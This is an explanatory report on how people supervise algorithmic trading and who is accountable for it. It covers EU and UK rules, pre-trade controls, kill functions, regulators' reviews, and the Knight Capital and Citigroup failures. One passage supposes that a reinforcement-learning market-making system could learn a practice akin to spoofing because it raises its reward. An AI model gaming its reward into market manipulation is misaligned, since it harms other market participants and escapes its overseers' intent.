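# Who answers for an automated trade: human supervision and accountability in algorithmic trading

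## What does a trading algorithm decide, and what is left to people?

In algorithmic trading, software sets at least one parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. Banks, brokers and fund managers rely on it, as do principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. By February 2026, professional trading without algorithms was the exception in the European Union, according to a briefing for national supervisors from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026).

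People remain responsible for automated trades. They write the software, choose its settings, watch it run, and answer to clients, regulators and courts for the results. Holding them responsible presumes that they could have known what the software would do and could have stopped it. An accountability gap arises when harm occurs but nobody can identify a responsible person, that person could not have prevented the harm, or the law provides no way to hold anyone accountable. How easily this happens depends on how firms divide decisions between software and staff.

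### From one decision to 126 orders

A fund manager's single purchase order usually reaches the market in many pieces. Beason and Wahal (2020), in *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms*, describe the path of an order through a typical American institution. The portfolio manager enters the order in an order management system, which tracks positions and cash, applies the firm's compliance rules and may combine the order with colleagues' orders for the same share. A trader on the trading desk then uses a second program, the execution management system, to send it to a broker and run it on one of the broker's algorithms. The algorithm splits the order, which traders now call the parent order, into child orders and submits these to exchanges and other venues, one after another or several at once. Reports of completed trades return along the same path, and the order management system divides the purchases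 among the funds.

If a buyer shows the market an order for half a million shares, sellers may raise their prices. The algorithm therefore splits this "parent" order into smaller "child" orders to try to hide how much is left to trade. Beason and Wahal studied 2.3 million parent orders that 961 institutions sent to one large broker between 2012 and 2016. The average parent order was for $287,000 of shares and ran for 84 minutes, though the median size was only $17,000. On average, a parent order generated 126 child orders, about one every 40 seconds, and 38 of them led to a trade.

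The trading desk chose the stock, whether to buy or sell, the total quantity, and the start and end times. It could also set a worst acceptable price and a cap on the order's share of market volume. The algorithm split this parent order into smaller child orders and decided each one's size, price, duration, visibility to other traders and venue. When the proportion of aggressively priced child orders (such as buy orders at the best price any seller was asking) rose by one standard deviation, the parent order's expected trading cost rose by 10 to 23 per cent. The institutions had no influence over the algorithm's decisions, but they could set limits and cancel, and Beason and Wahal found that they often did both.

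The few settings that people choose can matter more than all the decisions an algorithm then makes. On 6 May 2010 a large American investor set out to hedge its shareholdings by selling 75,000 futures on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The investor and its broker chose to use an algorithm rather than have traders manage the sale, according to *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference*, a speech from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. People chose the settings, under which the algorithm sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The TRADE's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun* reported that the same investor had begun a sale of similar size within the preceding twelve months, using price and time settings and some manual trading, and that the first 75,000 contracts had taken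 five hours to sell. On 6 May the algorithm sold roughly 35,000 in less than 14 minutes, during what traders now call the flash crash. Because its target was a share of volume, it sold faster as volume rose.

### Executing, quoting and choosing

Both examples involve execution algorithms, which carry out a decision that somebody has already made. One common type aims at the volume-weighted average price, or VWAP. It spreads an order over the day in proportion to expected trading volume, so that the client pays close to the market's average price.

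Market making leaves more to the software. A market maker uses its own capital to offer continuously to buy and sell at prices it sets, and tries to earn the difference between the buying and selling prices. Nobody at the firm decides on a particular trade, because trades happen when others accept the quotes that the software posts and revises. Staff choose the instruments, the limits on the firm's position and the models behind the prices.

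In other strategies, the software chooses what to trade. An arbitrage program looks for two prices that should match, then buys at the lower and sells at the higher, while a signal-based strategy buys and sells based on forecasts. The software also decides whether to trade, which the portfolio manager decided in the fund's case. A single firm may use more than one kind of algorithm. For example, a market maker that has accumulated too large a position may use an execution algorithm to sell it.

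### Why a trader's approval changes little in law

MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, covers all of these. It defines algorithmic trading, in the text reproduced in ESMA's *Article 4 Definitions*, as trading in which "a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders", with limited or no human intervention. The parameters it lists are whether to initiate the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after submission. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to venues, confirm them, process them without determining any trading parameter, or handle trades already executed.

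In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA rejected the argument that the rules on algorithmic trading do not apply when traders must authorise every order, because a human then intervenes in each trade. If software determined the price or the quantity, the trader's approval does not change that. On ESMA's reading, trading falls outside the definition only where people determine every parameter. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity also falls outside it, provided that the execution is not algorithmic.

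Under this reading, the phrase "limited or no human intervention" has very little effect, and the briefing is not binding. However, a companion regulation supports the reading. The UK version, in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, treats human intervention as limited or absent whenever an automated system makes decisions according to pre-determined parameters at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders. The reading also fits what approval amounts to in practice, since a trader who approves the average parent order in Beason and Wahal's data has seen one order out of 127.

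The legal definition does not distinguish between degrees of supervision, which matter a great deal for accountability. There are four arrangements to keep apart:

1. A person decides each order and sets all its parameters, perhaps with information from software.
2. Software proposes each order and a person approves it before it goes out.
3. Software sends orders by itself while a person watches and can intervene, for instance with a kill function, which cancels all open orders at once.
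4. Software sends orders by itself and people review the results afterwards.

Only the first arrangement falls outside the MiFID II definition. High-frequency trading cannot use the second, because the directive defines high-frequency trading partly by the absence of human intervention in individual orders. A single investment can combine several arrangements. For example, a fund manager decides on the purchase, and the child orders then go out under the third or the fourth. Those two differ in whether a person can react before the damage is done. Someone who watches a screen but cannot react in time is reviewing results afterwards, even if the firm's procedures call it something else.

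### Where AI enters

*AI in Trading* (February 2026) is the fullest recent account of AI in trading systems. It was published by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body of banks, investors and other participants in wholesale markets, and it sorts the uses of AI into support tools, input modules and system logic. Support tools handle tasks around a trade, such as extracting the details of a request from a chat message and filling in a trade ticket. Input modules, the use practitioners mention most, supply forecasts or measurements to a larger system that acts on them by conventional rules. In system logic, AI shapes the action itself, for example by choosing the trading venue or splitting a large order into smaller ones.

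If a VWAP algorithm uses AI to forecast the day's prices and volumes but fixed rules to split and schedule the order, the FMSB classes the AI as an input. The forecast still affects execution, because the algorithm will send out more of the order at three o'clock if the AI predicts heavy trading then. ESMA accordingly counts machine-learning strategies that influence trading parameters as determining them, even if those strategies take no part in execution.

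The FMSB found that trading systems in wholesale markets are not fully autonomous. People supervise them and can intervene, and the models' output passes through independent checks that do not rely on AI, including pre-trade controls that can block an order, before it reaches the market. The FMSB also reported that firms are not known to use generative AI directly in trading. In one of its case studies, language models turn news and central-bank data into signals for a currency-trading system, but they do so several steps before any order is placed.

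That finding rests on discussions with the FMSB's own members, who have an interest in reassuring regulators, and the review gives no count of firms or systems. It is still believable, partly because "fully autonomous" has the narrow meaning here of operating without human supervision or intervention. A system that sets every price and quantity by itself counts as supervised if somebody is watching it, so the finding could be true even if no person decides any individual trade. It also covers only wholesale markets, not the retail customers who have begun to give trading accounts to AI agents, which are software built on language models that plans and carries out a series of actions.

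### Who sees what

Many people share this kind of supervision. RTS 6, the EU technical standard on trading algorithms that the UK kept after Brexit, requires clear lines of accountability and a separation between the trading desk and the staff who control it. The standard, issued as the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), requires compliance staff to have only "a general understanding" of how the algorithms operate, but they must be in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical detail. They must also at all times be able to reach whoever can use the kill function. The table shows the usual division of work, which varies by firm.

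| Who | Work | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Writes and tests the algorithm | The code and test results; often works in a different country from the market concerned |
| Trader | Chooses the algorithm and its settings, watches it run | Parent orders, child orders and completed trades; seldom the code of a broker's algorithm |
| Risk manager | Helps set limits and monitors exposure | Positions, losses and breaches of limits |
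| Compliance officer | Checks that trading obeys the rules | Alerts about possible market abuse, and what technical staff explain |
| Model validator | Tests a model independently of its developers | Data, outputs and past accuracy; sometimes not the reason for a given output |
| Senior manager | Runs the business day to day and answers to the board | Approvals and reports that others prepare |
| Broker | Carries clients' orders to the market | The orders a client sends through it; not the reasons for them |
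| Venue | Matches buyers with sellers | The orders that reach it; not the parent order or the pieces sent elsewhere |

No one in the table sees the whole of a trade, so the scheme depends on people telling each other what they know. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how well that works at ten principal trading firms. It found that most kept complete inventories of their algorithms. At some firms, compliance staff had very strong technical knowledge and questioned developers closely before an algorithm went live, but at others they knew too little to challenge trading behaviour effectively. The review does not give the number of firms in each group, and ten is a small sample.

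### Three accountability gaps

Sometimes nobody can identify the person responsible. Firms differ over what counts as one trading strategy, and ESMA warns that this makes it hard to establish which strategy caused a disorderly market when several algorithms run at once. Some firms in the FCA review had inventories that did not name the people approved to operate an algorithm, and some had not documented who owned the pre-trade controls. The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight* describes two market disruptions, discussed in a US Securities and Exchange Commission staff report, for which no clear source ever emerged. However, a disruption may not have a single source.

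In other cases the firm can name someone, but that person could not have known of the danger or acted in time. The simplest example is a firm that uses another company's algorithm. The firm remains fully responsible for complying with RTS 6, but the FCA found firms that did not properly understand how their third-party algorithms had been developed and relied on the vendor to test them in simulation. A manager at such a firm answers for a fault that only the vendor could have discovered.

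Even when the people behind a trade are known and could have acted, there may also be no legal ground for holding them responsible, because careless execution does not necessarily break a rule. After the 2010 crash, investigators knew who had sold the futures and with what settings. The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that one finance professor called it "sloppy order execution", but that officials avoided saying whether the trade could lead to an investigation or punishment.

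Responsibility is harder to assign when the software learns. The FMSB considers a market-making system built by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn a higher numerical reward. Such a system could learn to place large orders and quickly cancel them because doing so improves its other trades. A human trader who placed orders intending to cancel them, in order to mislead others about supply or demand, would be spoofing. The FMSB wants every such system to have a named owner of the code and a named business owner who oversees its use. An investigator could then question both people, but where the offence depends on intent, it is possible that neither committed it.

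## How do firms keep a running algorithm under human control?

The FMSB wants every learning system to have a named owner, but naming someone doesn't in itself give them control over the algorithm. Many algorithms send orders faster than anyone can read them, so people control them mostly through decisions they make beforehand: whether to release the algorithm, what limits to place on it, and what should set off an alarm. RTS 6 prescribes when people must make those decisions. It also requires someone to watch the algorithm while it trades and to be able to stop it.

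### Approval and the inventory

Before a firm deploys a new algorithm or makes a substantial update, a person designated by senior management must authorise it. The European Commission's text of RTS 6 also requires a record of every material change, meaning a modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour or risk and so requires new testing. The record must show what changed and when, who made the change and who approved it. Firms must also tell compliance staff, risk managers and the traders in charge of the algorithm about any change in how the system functions.

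Deciding which changes are material takes judgement. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) lists changes after which a firm should consider testing again, including a new market, a different way of splitting orders, a replacement data feed and a retrained machine-learning component. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Most of the ten principal trading firms that the FCA reviewed in 2025 had a clear definition of a material change, but others had not clearly documented theirs. Some firms required a senior manager to approve every change, however small, and some looked back for changes that staff had wrongly classed as immaterial.

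RTS 6 also requires a firm to be able to trace each order back to a particular algorithm and to a trader, desk or client. An inventory of algorithms makes this tracing easier. The most detailed inventories in the FCA's review named each algorithm's owner, approved operators and markets, and described its intended behaviour. That description is useful at every later stage, because staff can hardly tell that an algorithm is going wrong unless they know what it should do.

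### Testing and limited release

Conformance testing checks that an algorithm interacts as intended with the system a trading venue uses to match buyers and sellers, and that it correctly processes the data the venue sends. Firms must run these tests before deploying or materially updating an algorithm, when they first join a venue, and when the venue makes a material change to its systems. An algorithm with a ruinous strategy can still pass if it sends valid orders and reads the data correctly.

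Simulation testing examines the strategy's behaviour in a test environment separate from the firm's live systems. Its purpose is to ensure that the algorithm does not "behave in an unintended manner" or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working when markets are under stress. No test can strictly ensure this, because a firm can simulate only the conditions its staff think of. In the FCA's review, some firms invented stressful scenarios, some replayed past periods of market stress, and some did both. The better firms added each new episode of stress to their test data soon after it happened, while others tested too narrow a range of conditions.

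Simple replays of past data also fail to show how the market would respond to the algorithm's own orders, because the recorded prices and volumes are fixed. They would miss, for example, the feedback that was possible in the flash crash of 2010, when the selling algorithm's own trades could add to the market volume that set its pace.

RTS 6 separately requires an annual test of capacity. The firm must run its systems at twice the highest number of messages it sent and received in the previous six months, and at twice its highest trading volume in that period. The test also covers the firm's controls, including the kill function and the monitoring systems, which it is most likely to need when traffic is heaviest. ESMA expects only reasonable assurance on the trading volume part, acknowledging that it is harder to simulate because the test has to follow each trade from the creation of the order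 to the processing afterwards. Because the benchmark is based on the previous six months, a firm that tests after a quiet period prepares for a smaller surge than one that tests after a crisis.

Once an algorithm has passed its tests, the firm must set limits before the algorithm starts trading. These cover the number of instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up and the number of venues it uses. The FCA found that firms released algorithms slowly and in phases. Some sent small pilot trades to the live market and examined each one closely. Before using an algorithm in a different market, many firms scrutinised it as closely as a new one, even if it had already run for years elsewhere.

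### Limits on each order

Once the algorithm is live, every order it generates must pass the firm's pre-trade controls before it reaches a venue. RTS 6 requires five kinds:

- Price collars block or cancel orders outside a set price range, both order by order and over a period of time.
- A maximum order value blocks orders worth an uncommonly large amount of money.
- A maximum order volume blocks orders for an uncommonly large number of shares or contracts.
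- Message limits stop the firm from sending a venue too many new orders, changes and cancellations.
- Execution throttles count how often a strategy has run and switch it off after a set number of repetitions, until a designated member of staff turns it on again.

The limits on value and volume overlap, but each catches errors that the other misses. With a value limit of $500,000, an order for one million shares at $0.40 would pass, because it is worth only $400,000. A volume limit of 100,000 shares would stop it.

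Firms must also set limits on their market and credit risk and automatically block orders that risk breaching those limits. Where appropriate, these limits apply to a single client, instrument, trader or desk, or to the whole firm. Many firms in the FCA's review ran their pre-trade controls on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not get past the firm's own gateway to the market.

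RTS 6 does not set values for any of the limits. ESMA expects traders, risk managers and compliance staff to set them together, with support from IT, and to document their reasons using quantitative data. The limits should reflect how heavily the instrument trades, how much its price moves, and the full range of signals on which the algorithm might act. Those signals may come from reinforcement learning or generative AI, and ESMA notes that conventional trading software often acts on them without human intervention. Firms should also count how often each control has blocked an order. The count needs interpretation, because a limit that has never blocked an order may suit the firm's trading or be far too high.

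These controls are either hard blocks, which stop an order, or soft blocks, which have a lower threshold and warn the trader, who may decide to go ahead. With a soft block at $300,000 and a hard block at $500,000, an order for $400,000 would produce a warning and an order for $1 million would be stopped. ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft ones. It suggests that overriding a warning should take some effort, such as retyping the order's details, so that traders don't dismiss it by habit.

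ESMA does not consider a block to be hard if a trader or trading desk can override it. Traders must not be able to bypass a hard block by changing its settings or splitting the blocked order. RTS 6 allows a firm to submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the decision and a designated person must authorise it.

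Soft blocks depend on someone having time to respond. A trader entering a large order by hand can have that time, but nobody can consider a separate warning for each of several orders a second. When an algorithm sends orders that quickly, soft blocks are more useful to the staff who monitor it, and ESMA wants repeated warnings to alert them to unusual activity.

Brokers and trading venues also run checks. Under direct electronic access, a client sends orders to a trading venue through a broker's connection. The broker must pass those orders through its own pre-trade controls, which only the broker may set or change. The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* also requires trading venues to operate price collars and limits on order value and volume. ESMA does not allow firms to rely on the venue's checks alone. A venue that cannot see the parent order may be unable to tell that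 a small order is part of a large mistake.

### A million dollars in small orders

Suppose a firm has a hard block at $500,000 per order and a share costs $50. A single order for 20,000 shares is worth $1,000,000, so the control blocks it. If an algorithm splits the same purchase into 100 child orders of 200 shares, each order is worth $10,000 and all of them pass.

The 100 orders, which total 20,000 shares, are a mistake if the firm meant to buy only 2,000. This could happen in two ways. The trader might type an extra zero, in which case the algorithm correctly carries out a mistaken parent order. Or the trader might type 2,000, but a fault might stop the algorithm from keeping track of its own orders, so that it keeps sending more. In its briefing, ESMA asks for controls against both errors: a limit on the parent order and on each child order, and a running total of the child orders that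 must not exceed the parent.

| Control | Trader types 20,000 instead of 2,000 | Trader types 2,000; faulty algorithm tries to buy 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 limit on each child order | All 100 orders pass | All 100 orders pass |
| $500,000 limit on the parent order | Blocks the $1,000,000 parent order before any child order goes out | Passes, because the parent order is worth $100,000 |
| Running total of child orders, compared with the parent order | Passes, because both come to 20,000 shares | Blocks the 11th child order, which would bring the total to 2,200 shares |
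| $500,000 limit on the strategy's total purchases | Blocks the 51st child order, which would bring the total to $510,000 | Blocks the 51st child order |

The running total catches the faulty algorithm soonest, after $100,000 of orders, but it cannot detect the typing mistake. The limit on the strategy's total purchases catches both, but only after letting through $500,000 of orders. An execution throttle would also stop the faulty algorithm if the firm set it at 20 repetitions and counted each child order as one, switching the strategy off after $200,000 of orders. A message limit would probably not help, because 100 messages are very few for an algorithm that normally sends thousands.

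The running total works only if it includes orders as soon as the algorithm sends them, as RTS 6 requires for the pre-trade limits. If the firm counted only completed trades, the faulty algorithm could place all 100 orders before any of them traded.

Smaller mistakes can get past every control in the table. If the trader types 8,000 shares instead of 800, the parent order is worth $400,000, which is below the limits, and the child orders add up to what the trader entered. Lower limits would catch the error, but they would also block legitimate orders of the same size. The average parent order in Beason and Wahal's study was worth $287,000, so a firm with similar clients could not lower its parent limit much, and only someone who knows what the client wanted could spot the error.

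### Watching and stopping

RTS 6 requires the trader in charge of an algorithm to monitor it in real time while the firm is sending orders. The risk management function or a separate risk control function must also monitor it in real time. That function must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. ESMA adds that the head of a trading desk is not independent of the desk's traders. An IT department does not qualify either, because it lacks the powers and tools to challenge a trader. Regulators and trading venues must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times, and firms must periodically test their emergency contact procedures.

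The monitoring software must produce an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it. The human response has no fixed deadline but must come "as soon as possible". Suppose a faulty algorithm sends 100 orders a second, each worth $10,000, and no pre-trade control stops it. If the alert appears after five seconds, the algorithm has already sent $5 million of orders. If the trader needs another 30 seconds to understand the alert and act, the total reaches $35 million. An algorithm that sends a child order every 40 seconds, the average in Beason and Wahal's data, would send at most one more order in those 35 seconds. Staff who can supervise a slow algorithm effectively can therefore be almost useless with a fast one, even when they follow the same procedure.

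Monitoring staff can cancel individual orders, suspend an algorithm in one market or for one client, or withdraw the firm from the market. The most drastic measure is the kill function, which under RTS 6 must work immediately, at any or all venues, and on clients' orders as well as the firm's own.

Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades. It may even leave the firm worse off, for example if the firm has bought one share but not yet sold another to offset the risk. It also may not stop the algorithm from sending new orders, so the firm needs a way to shut the algorithm down as well. RTS 6 therefore requires a plan that covers when to use the kill function, how to shut down without disrupting the market, and how to manage the remaining positions. Interest in stopping mechanisms has grown with the use of AI. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain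 AI meltdowns* (2026) reported on the central bank's work in July.

Firms must also compare their own trading logs with the records of venues, brokers and clearing firms, in real time if those organisations supply the information in real time. This matters because a control may rely on the same faulty records as the algorithm. In the worked example, the running total would fail if the firm's systems had not registered the earlier orders, but the venue's records would still show them.

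### Surveillance for market abuse

The limits described so far are not designed to catch manipulation. A spoofer's orders may each have an ordinary size and price, so firms must run separate surveillance software over all their orders and trades, including those of their clients. The software must be able to replay past trading in detail, and firms must review its settings at least once a year.

Surveillance works more slowly than the other controls. Its alerts must be ready by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of the next trading day if the process involves manual work. So an algorithm that starts manipulating prices in the morning could continue until the market closes without breaking any limit. Staff then have to investigate the alerts, and the FCA found that at some firms a few people handled so many that they were under significant pressure. Some firms had no formal procedure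 for investigations, which often meant that alerts took longer to close.

The delay makes earlier testing more important, but during testing some of the firms focused on whether an algorithm worked properly. They considered conduct risks, such as manipulation, more thoroughly only after it had traded. A firm that does this with a reinforcement-learning system might not discover that the system has learned something like spoofing until it receives an alert about live trading. The FCA wants firms to consider conduct throughout development and testing.

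### What supervisors found

The FCA's review of ten firms, ranging from small to large, is the most detailed recent account of how these controls work in practice. Firms must assess their own compliance with RTS 6 every year. The FCA first read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, and checked whether the firm had addressed every part of the standard and whether the evidence supported its conclusions. It then requested data and examined particular areas more closely, partly through meetings with the firms.

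The FCA found that self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018, that most firms understood their obligations, and that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls. It based the last finding on documents, data and meetings, and does not report sending test orders or triggering alerts to see how the controls and staff responded. Its evidence is therefore stronger on how firms organise their controls than on how well those controls would work in an emergency.

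Several of the weaknesses concerned ownership. Besides the controls without a documented owner and the inventories that omitted approved operators, the FCA found firms that were unclear about who owned important parts of the deployment process. Without an owner to maintain it, a limit may stay at the level someone chose years ago, even if the firm now trades different instruments in larger amounts.

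Another weakness was that some compliance staff could not effectively challenge trading behaviour, and some had a poor understanding of the controls. RTS 6 requires firms to ensure that compliance and risk staff have enough knowledge and authority to challenge the people responsible for an algorithm. Authority is of little use without knowledge, because a compliance officer who cannot follow a developer's explanation has no basis for rejecting it.

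The FCA gave all ten firms individual feedback. It also used attestations, in which a firm formally confirms that it has made or will make the necessary improvements. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's reply to a freedom-of-information request, states that the attestations involved two firms and that the FCA had made no further data requests since completing the review, although the reply came only a month after the review was published.

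ESMA's exercise was broader, but the public knows less about its results. In January 2024 ESMA (2024) announced that it and national regulators would examine the pre-trade controls of EU investment firms that use algorithms. They had already sent questionnaires to a sample of firms after the flash crash of May 2022, which began with a mistaken Citigroup trade. The new exercise covered how firms calibrated their controls, used hard and soft blocks, and set credit and risk limits. It also covered who monitored the controls and what happened when firms outsourced trading outside the EU.

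The supervisory exercise on pre-trade controls had ended by July 2025. Most firms had built these controls into their trading and risk management, but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre trade controls under MiFID II* (2025). ESMA has not said how many firms fell short or in what way. In 2026 it issued guidance that a block which traders can override is not a hard block, and that checking only child orders is not enough. This suggests that some firms had fallen short on these points.

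The two exercises do not necessarily conflict, because the FCA looked at ten specialists whose business depends on algorithms, while ESMA looked at investment firms more generally. The FCA has had more cause for concern about other parts of the British market. Its *Wholesale Markets Regulatory Priorities* (2026) covers banks, brokers and trading venues as well as principal trading firms. Firms reported 170 operational incidents to the FCA in 2025, and third parties were the root cause of 26 per cent of them, according to CMS's *FCA outlines Regulatory Priorities for Wholesale Markets, and announces new initiatives*. These figures cover operational failures of every kind, so they do not show how often trading controls failed.

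In November 2026, the FCA told wholesale banks to strengthen their algorithmic trading controls, among other systems, after it found failures that had led to unintended trading positions and undetected gaps in monitoring, according to *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026). Undetected gaps are particularly dangerous because the people watching the screens may take the absence of alerts to mean that nothing is wrong.

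## Why did people fail to stop Knight Capital's and Citigroup's algorithms in time?

At Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022, software produced warnings before the bad trades or within seconds of the first one, and staff received them, so a lack of alerts does not explain what happened. The regulators' orders describe in detail what staff saw and how they responded. Both firms settled, so no court tested these findings, and Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

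### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, received parent orders from other parts of the firm and split them into child orders. Knight wrote new code so that SMARS could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders, which was due to open on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the disaster to a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers.

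Power Peg once relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for a parent order and stopped the child orders when the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders however many had already traded, but this did no harm while nobody used it. In 2012 the developers reused the switch that had turned Power Peg on, intending it to start the new retail code instead, and planned to delete the old code at the same time.

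Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on its eight SMARS servers in stages, but a technician missed one. No written procedure required a second person to check the work, and nobody did. When Knight began trading on 1 August, seven servers had the new code, but the switch still started Power Peg on the eighth.

The first sign of trouble at Knight came at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began emailing a group of staff as SMARS processed some customers' orders for early trading. The emails mentioned SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". The group had received 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The SEC's order does not identify the recipients or what they had the authority to switch off. Even an attentive reader would have needed to know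 the code's history to recognize the problem, because a message saying that an obsolete function is disabled sounds reassuring.

At 9:30 the seven updated servers handled the retail orders correctly. The eighth sent child orders in rapid sequence and kept sending them after the parent orders were complete. Another part of Knight's systems had registered the completion, but that information never reached SMARS. Knight lacked the running total of child orders that ESMA now asks firms to keep.

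When the market opened, Knight's senior staff noticed large positions building up in the 33 Account, an internal account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled order. The screen staff used to monitor these positions did not show the account's $2 million limit, gave no automatic alerts, fell behind when trading was heavy, and could not block orders. Because the account also collected positions from other sources, staff could not quickly tell where these came from.

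Knight left the problem mainly to its technology team, which searched for the cause while SMARS stayed connected to the market. The firm had no procedure for such incidents and had given the team no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Undoing the latest change is a common first step when software fails, but here it made the problem worse because incoming orders still carried the switch setting, which now started Power Peg on those servers too.

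Knight stopped the orders about 45 minutes after the market opened. By then SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The firm held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event. Knight could also have built an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. In an earlier mistake, in October 2011, a trading desk used test data to generate live quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not consider broadly whether others could also send erroneous orders.

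### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

At Citigroup, the software worked largely as designed, and a trader made the original error. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, the bank's London broker received a request to sell 24,800 futures on the MSCI World share index. A trader set out to hedge part of the resulting risk by selling $58 million of European shares. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe the morning's events. The PRA (Prudential Regulation Authority) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety and soundness of banks.

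A tool for building such baskets of shares was unavailable, so the trader used the order management system directly and typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for dollars. At about $7,684 a unit, this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The screen normally showed the order's value, calculated by multiplying the number of units by the index price. That morning the price feed had failed and the system used −1 as the price. The screen therefore showed a value of −58,000,000, and the trader, who expected to see 58 million, went ahead.

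| Time | What someone could see | What that person could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:48 | The electronic execution desk, which usually watched clients' orders, now also had the alerts for in-house orders | Escalate alerts; release suspended orders | It took over because the usual desk was on scheduled leave |
| 08:54 | The trader saw −58,000,000 in one field; other fields showed the true value | Correct or abandon the basket | The trader checked only the first field |
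| 08:56 | The trader saw the first 18 lines of a list of 711 warnings | Cancel everything or override the soft blocks | The trader overrode them; hard blocks stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| 08:56 | The trader saw a confirmation box with 291 orders worth about $196 billion | Decline to confirm | The trader clicked "OK" |
| 08:56:40 to 08:56:46 | The execution desk received 284 alerts about orders above $25 million, all visibly linked to one trader | Warn the trader | The desk did not escalate them |
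| Next few minutes | The execution desk saw European share prices falling and many suspended orders | Warn the trader | It called other desks and read the newswires to find out why the market was falling |
| 09:07 | The trader saw a short position of $800 million, growing quickly, instead of a long one of $1.075 billion | Cancel the basket | The trader found the error and tried several times to cancel |
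| 09:10:30 | | | The cancellation succeeded |
| 09:31 | A separate risk and controls team had received 8 of 234 suspension alerts | Escalate | It emailed the execution desk, and followed up four hours later |

The list of warnings at 08:56 was little help. It mixed 65 hard-block messages with 646 soft ones, and the trader could override all the soft ones with a single click, without scrolling. The warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom of the list and showed no figure because of the failed price feed. The confirmation box showed a figure nearly 3,400 times the intended sale, but by then the trader had already checked a number that looked right.

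A hard block on the value of the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block in place since May 2013, but the London desk had none. London did have a hard block on any order above $2 billion for a single company's shares. The intended orders averaged about $166,000, so the limit was some 12,000 times the size of a typical order and too high to catch an ordinary slip. Even the mistaken orders averaged only $1.3 billion. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

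Monitoring failed for mundane reasons. The desk that normally watched in-house orders had been trying to fill a vacancy for a year. Its stand-in was busy with clients asking why the market was falling, and did not at first connect the fall with an order from its own bank. The risk and controls team saw only a few of the suspensions because its software had filtered out the rest.

Some of Citigroup's controls did work. Automatic checks suspended $163 billion of the $189 billion of orders that reached the trading algorithm, though only after those orders had begun to trade. The algorithm, a volume-weighted average price (VWAP) type, also traded slowly. It sold $1.4 billion of shares in total, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

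An index of European shares fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA notes only that the fall coincided with the sales, but according to Banking Dive, the German supervisor, BaFin, held that Citigroup's failures had led to the crash. The regulators' three penalties all fell on companies. The FCA fined Citigroup's London broker £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. BaFin (2024) fined Citigroup's German subsidiary almost €13 million for lacking effective limits and controls against erroneous orders.

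### The cost of each minute

Knight lost $460 million in about 45 minutes, so each minute of delay cost it roughly $10 million on average. The firm later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013), as much as it had lost in a little over a minute.

| | Knight Capital | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first bad order to stop | About 45 minutes | 13 minutes 50 seconds |
| Total loss | $460 million | $48 million |
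| Average loss per minute | $10.2 million | $3.5 million |
| Average loss in two minutes | $20 million | $7 million |

Knight probably lost money more slowly than its average rate while one server was faulty, and faster after the attempted repair spread the fault to all eight. Its orders were also moving prices. In 37 of the stocks, they made up more than half of all trading, and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. If Knight had shut the system down after five minutes, it would have lost about $51 million at the average rate, and possibly much less.

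Knight's positions grew even faster, by an average of $148 million a minute, to $6.65 billion. At that pace the 33 Account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second, too fast for anyone watching a screen to react. A person could have enforced a $1 billion limit, which the account would have taken nearly seven minutes to reach, but by then the firm would have lost around $69 million. Keeping such a loss small therefore requires an automatic control, though a human supervisor can still limit it.

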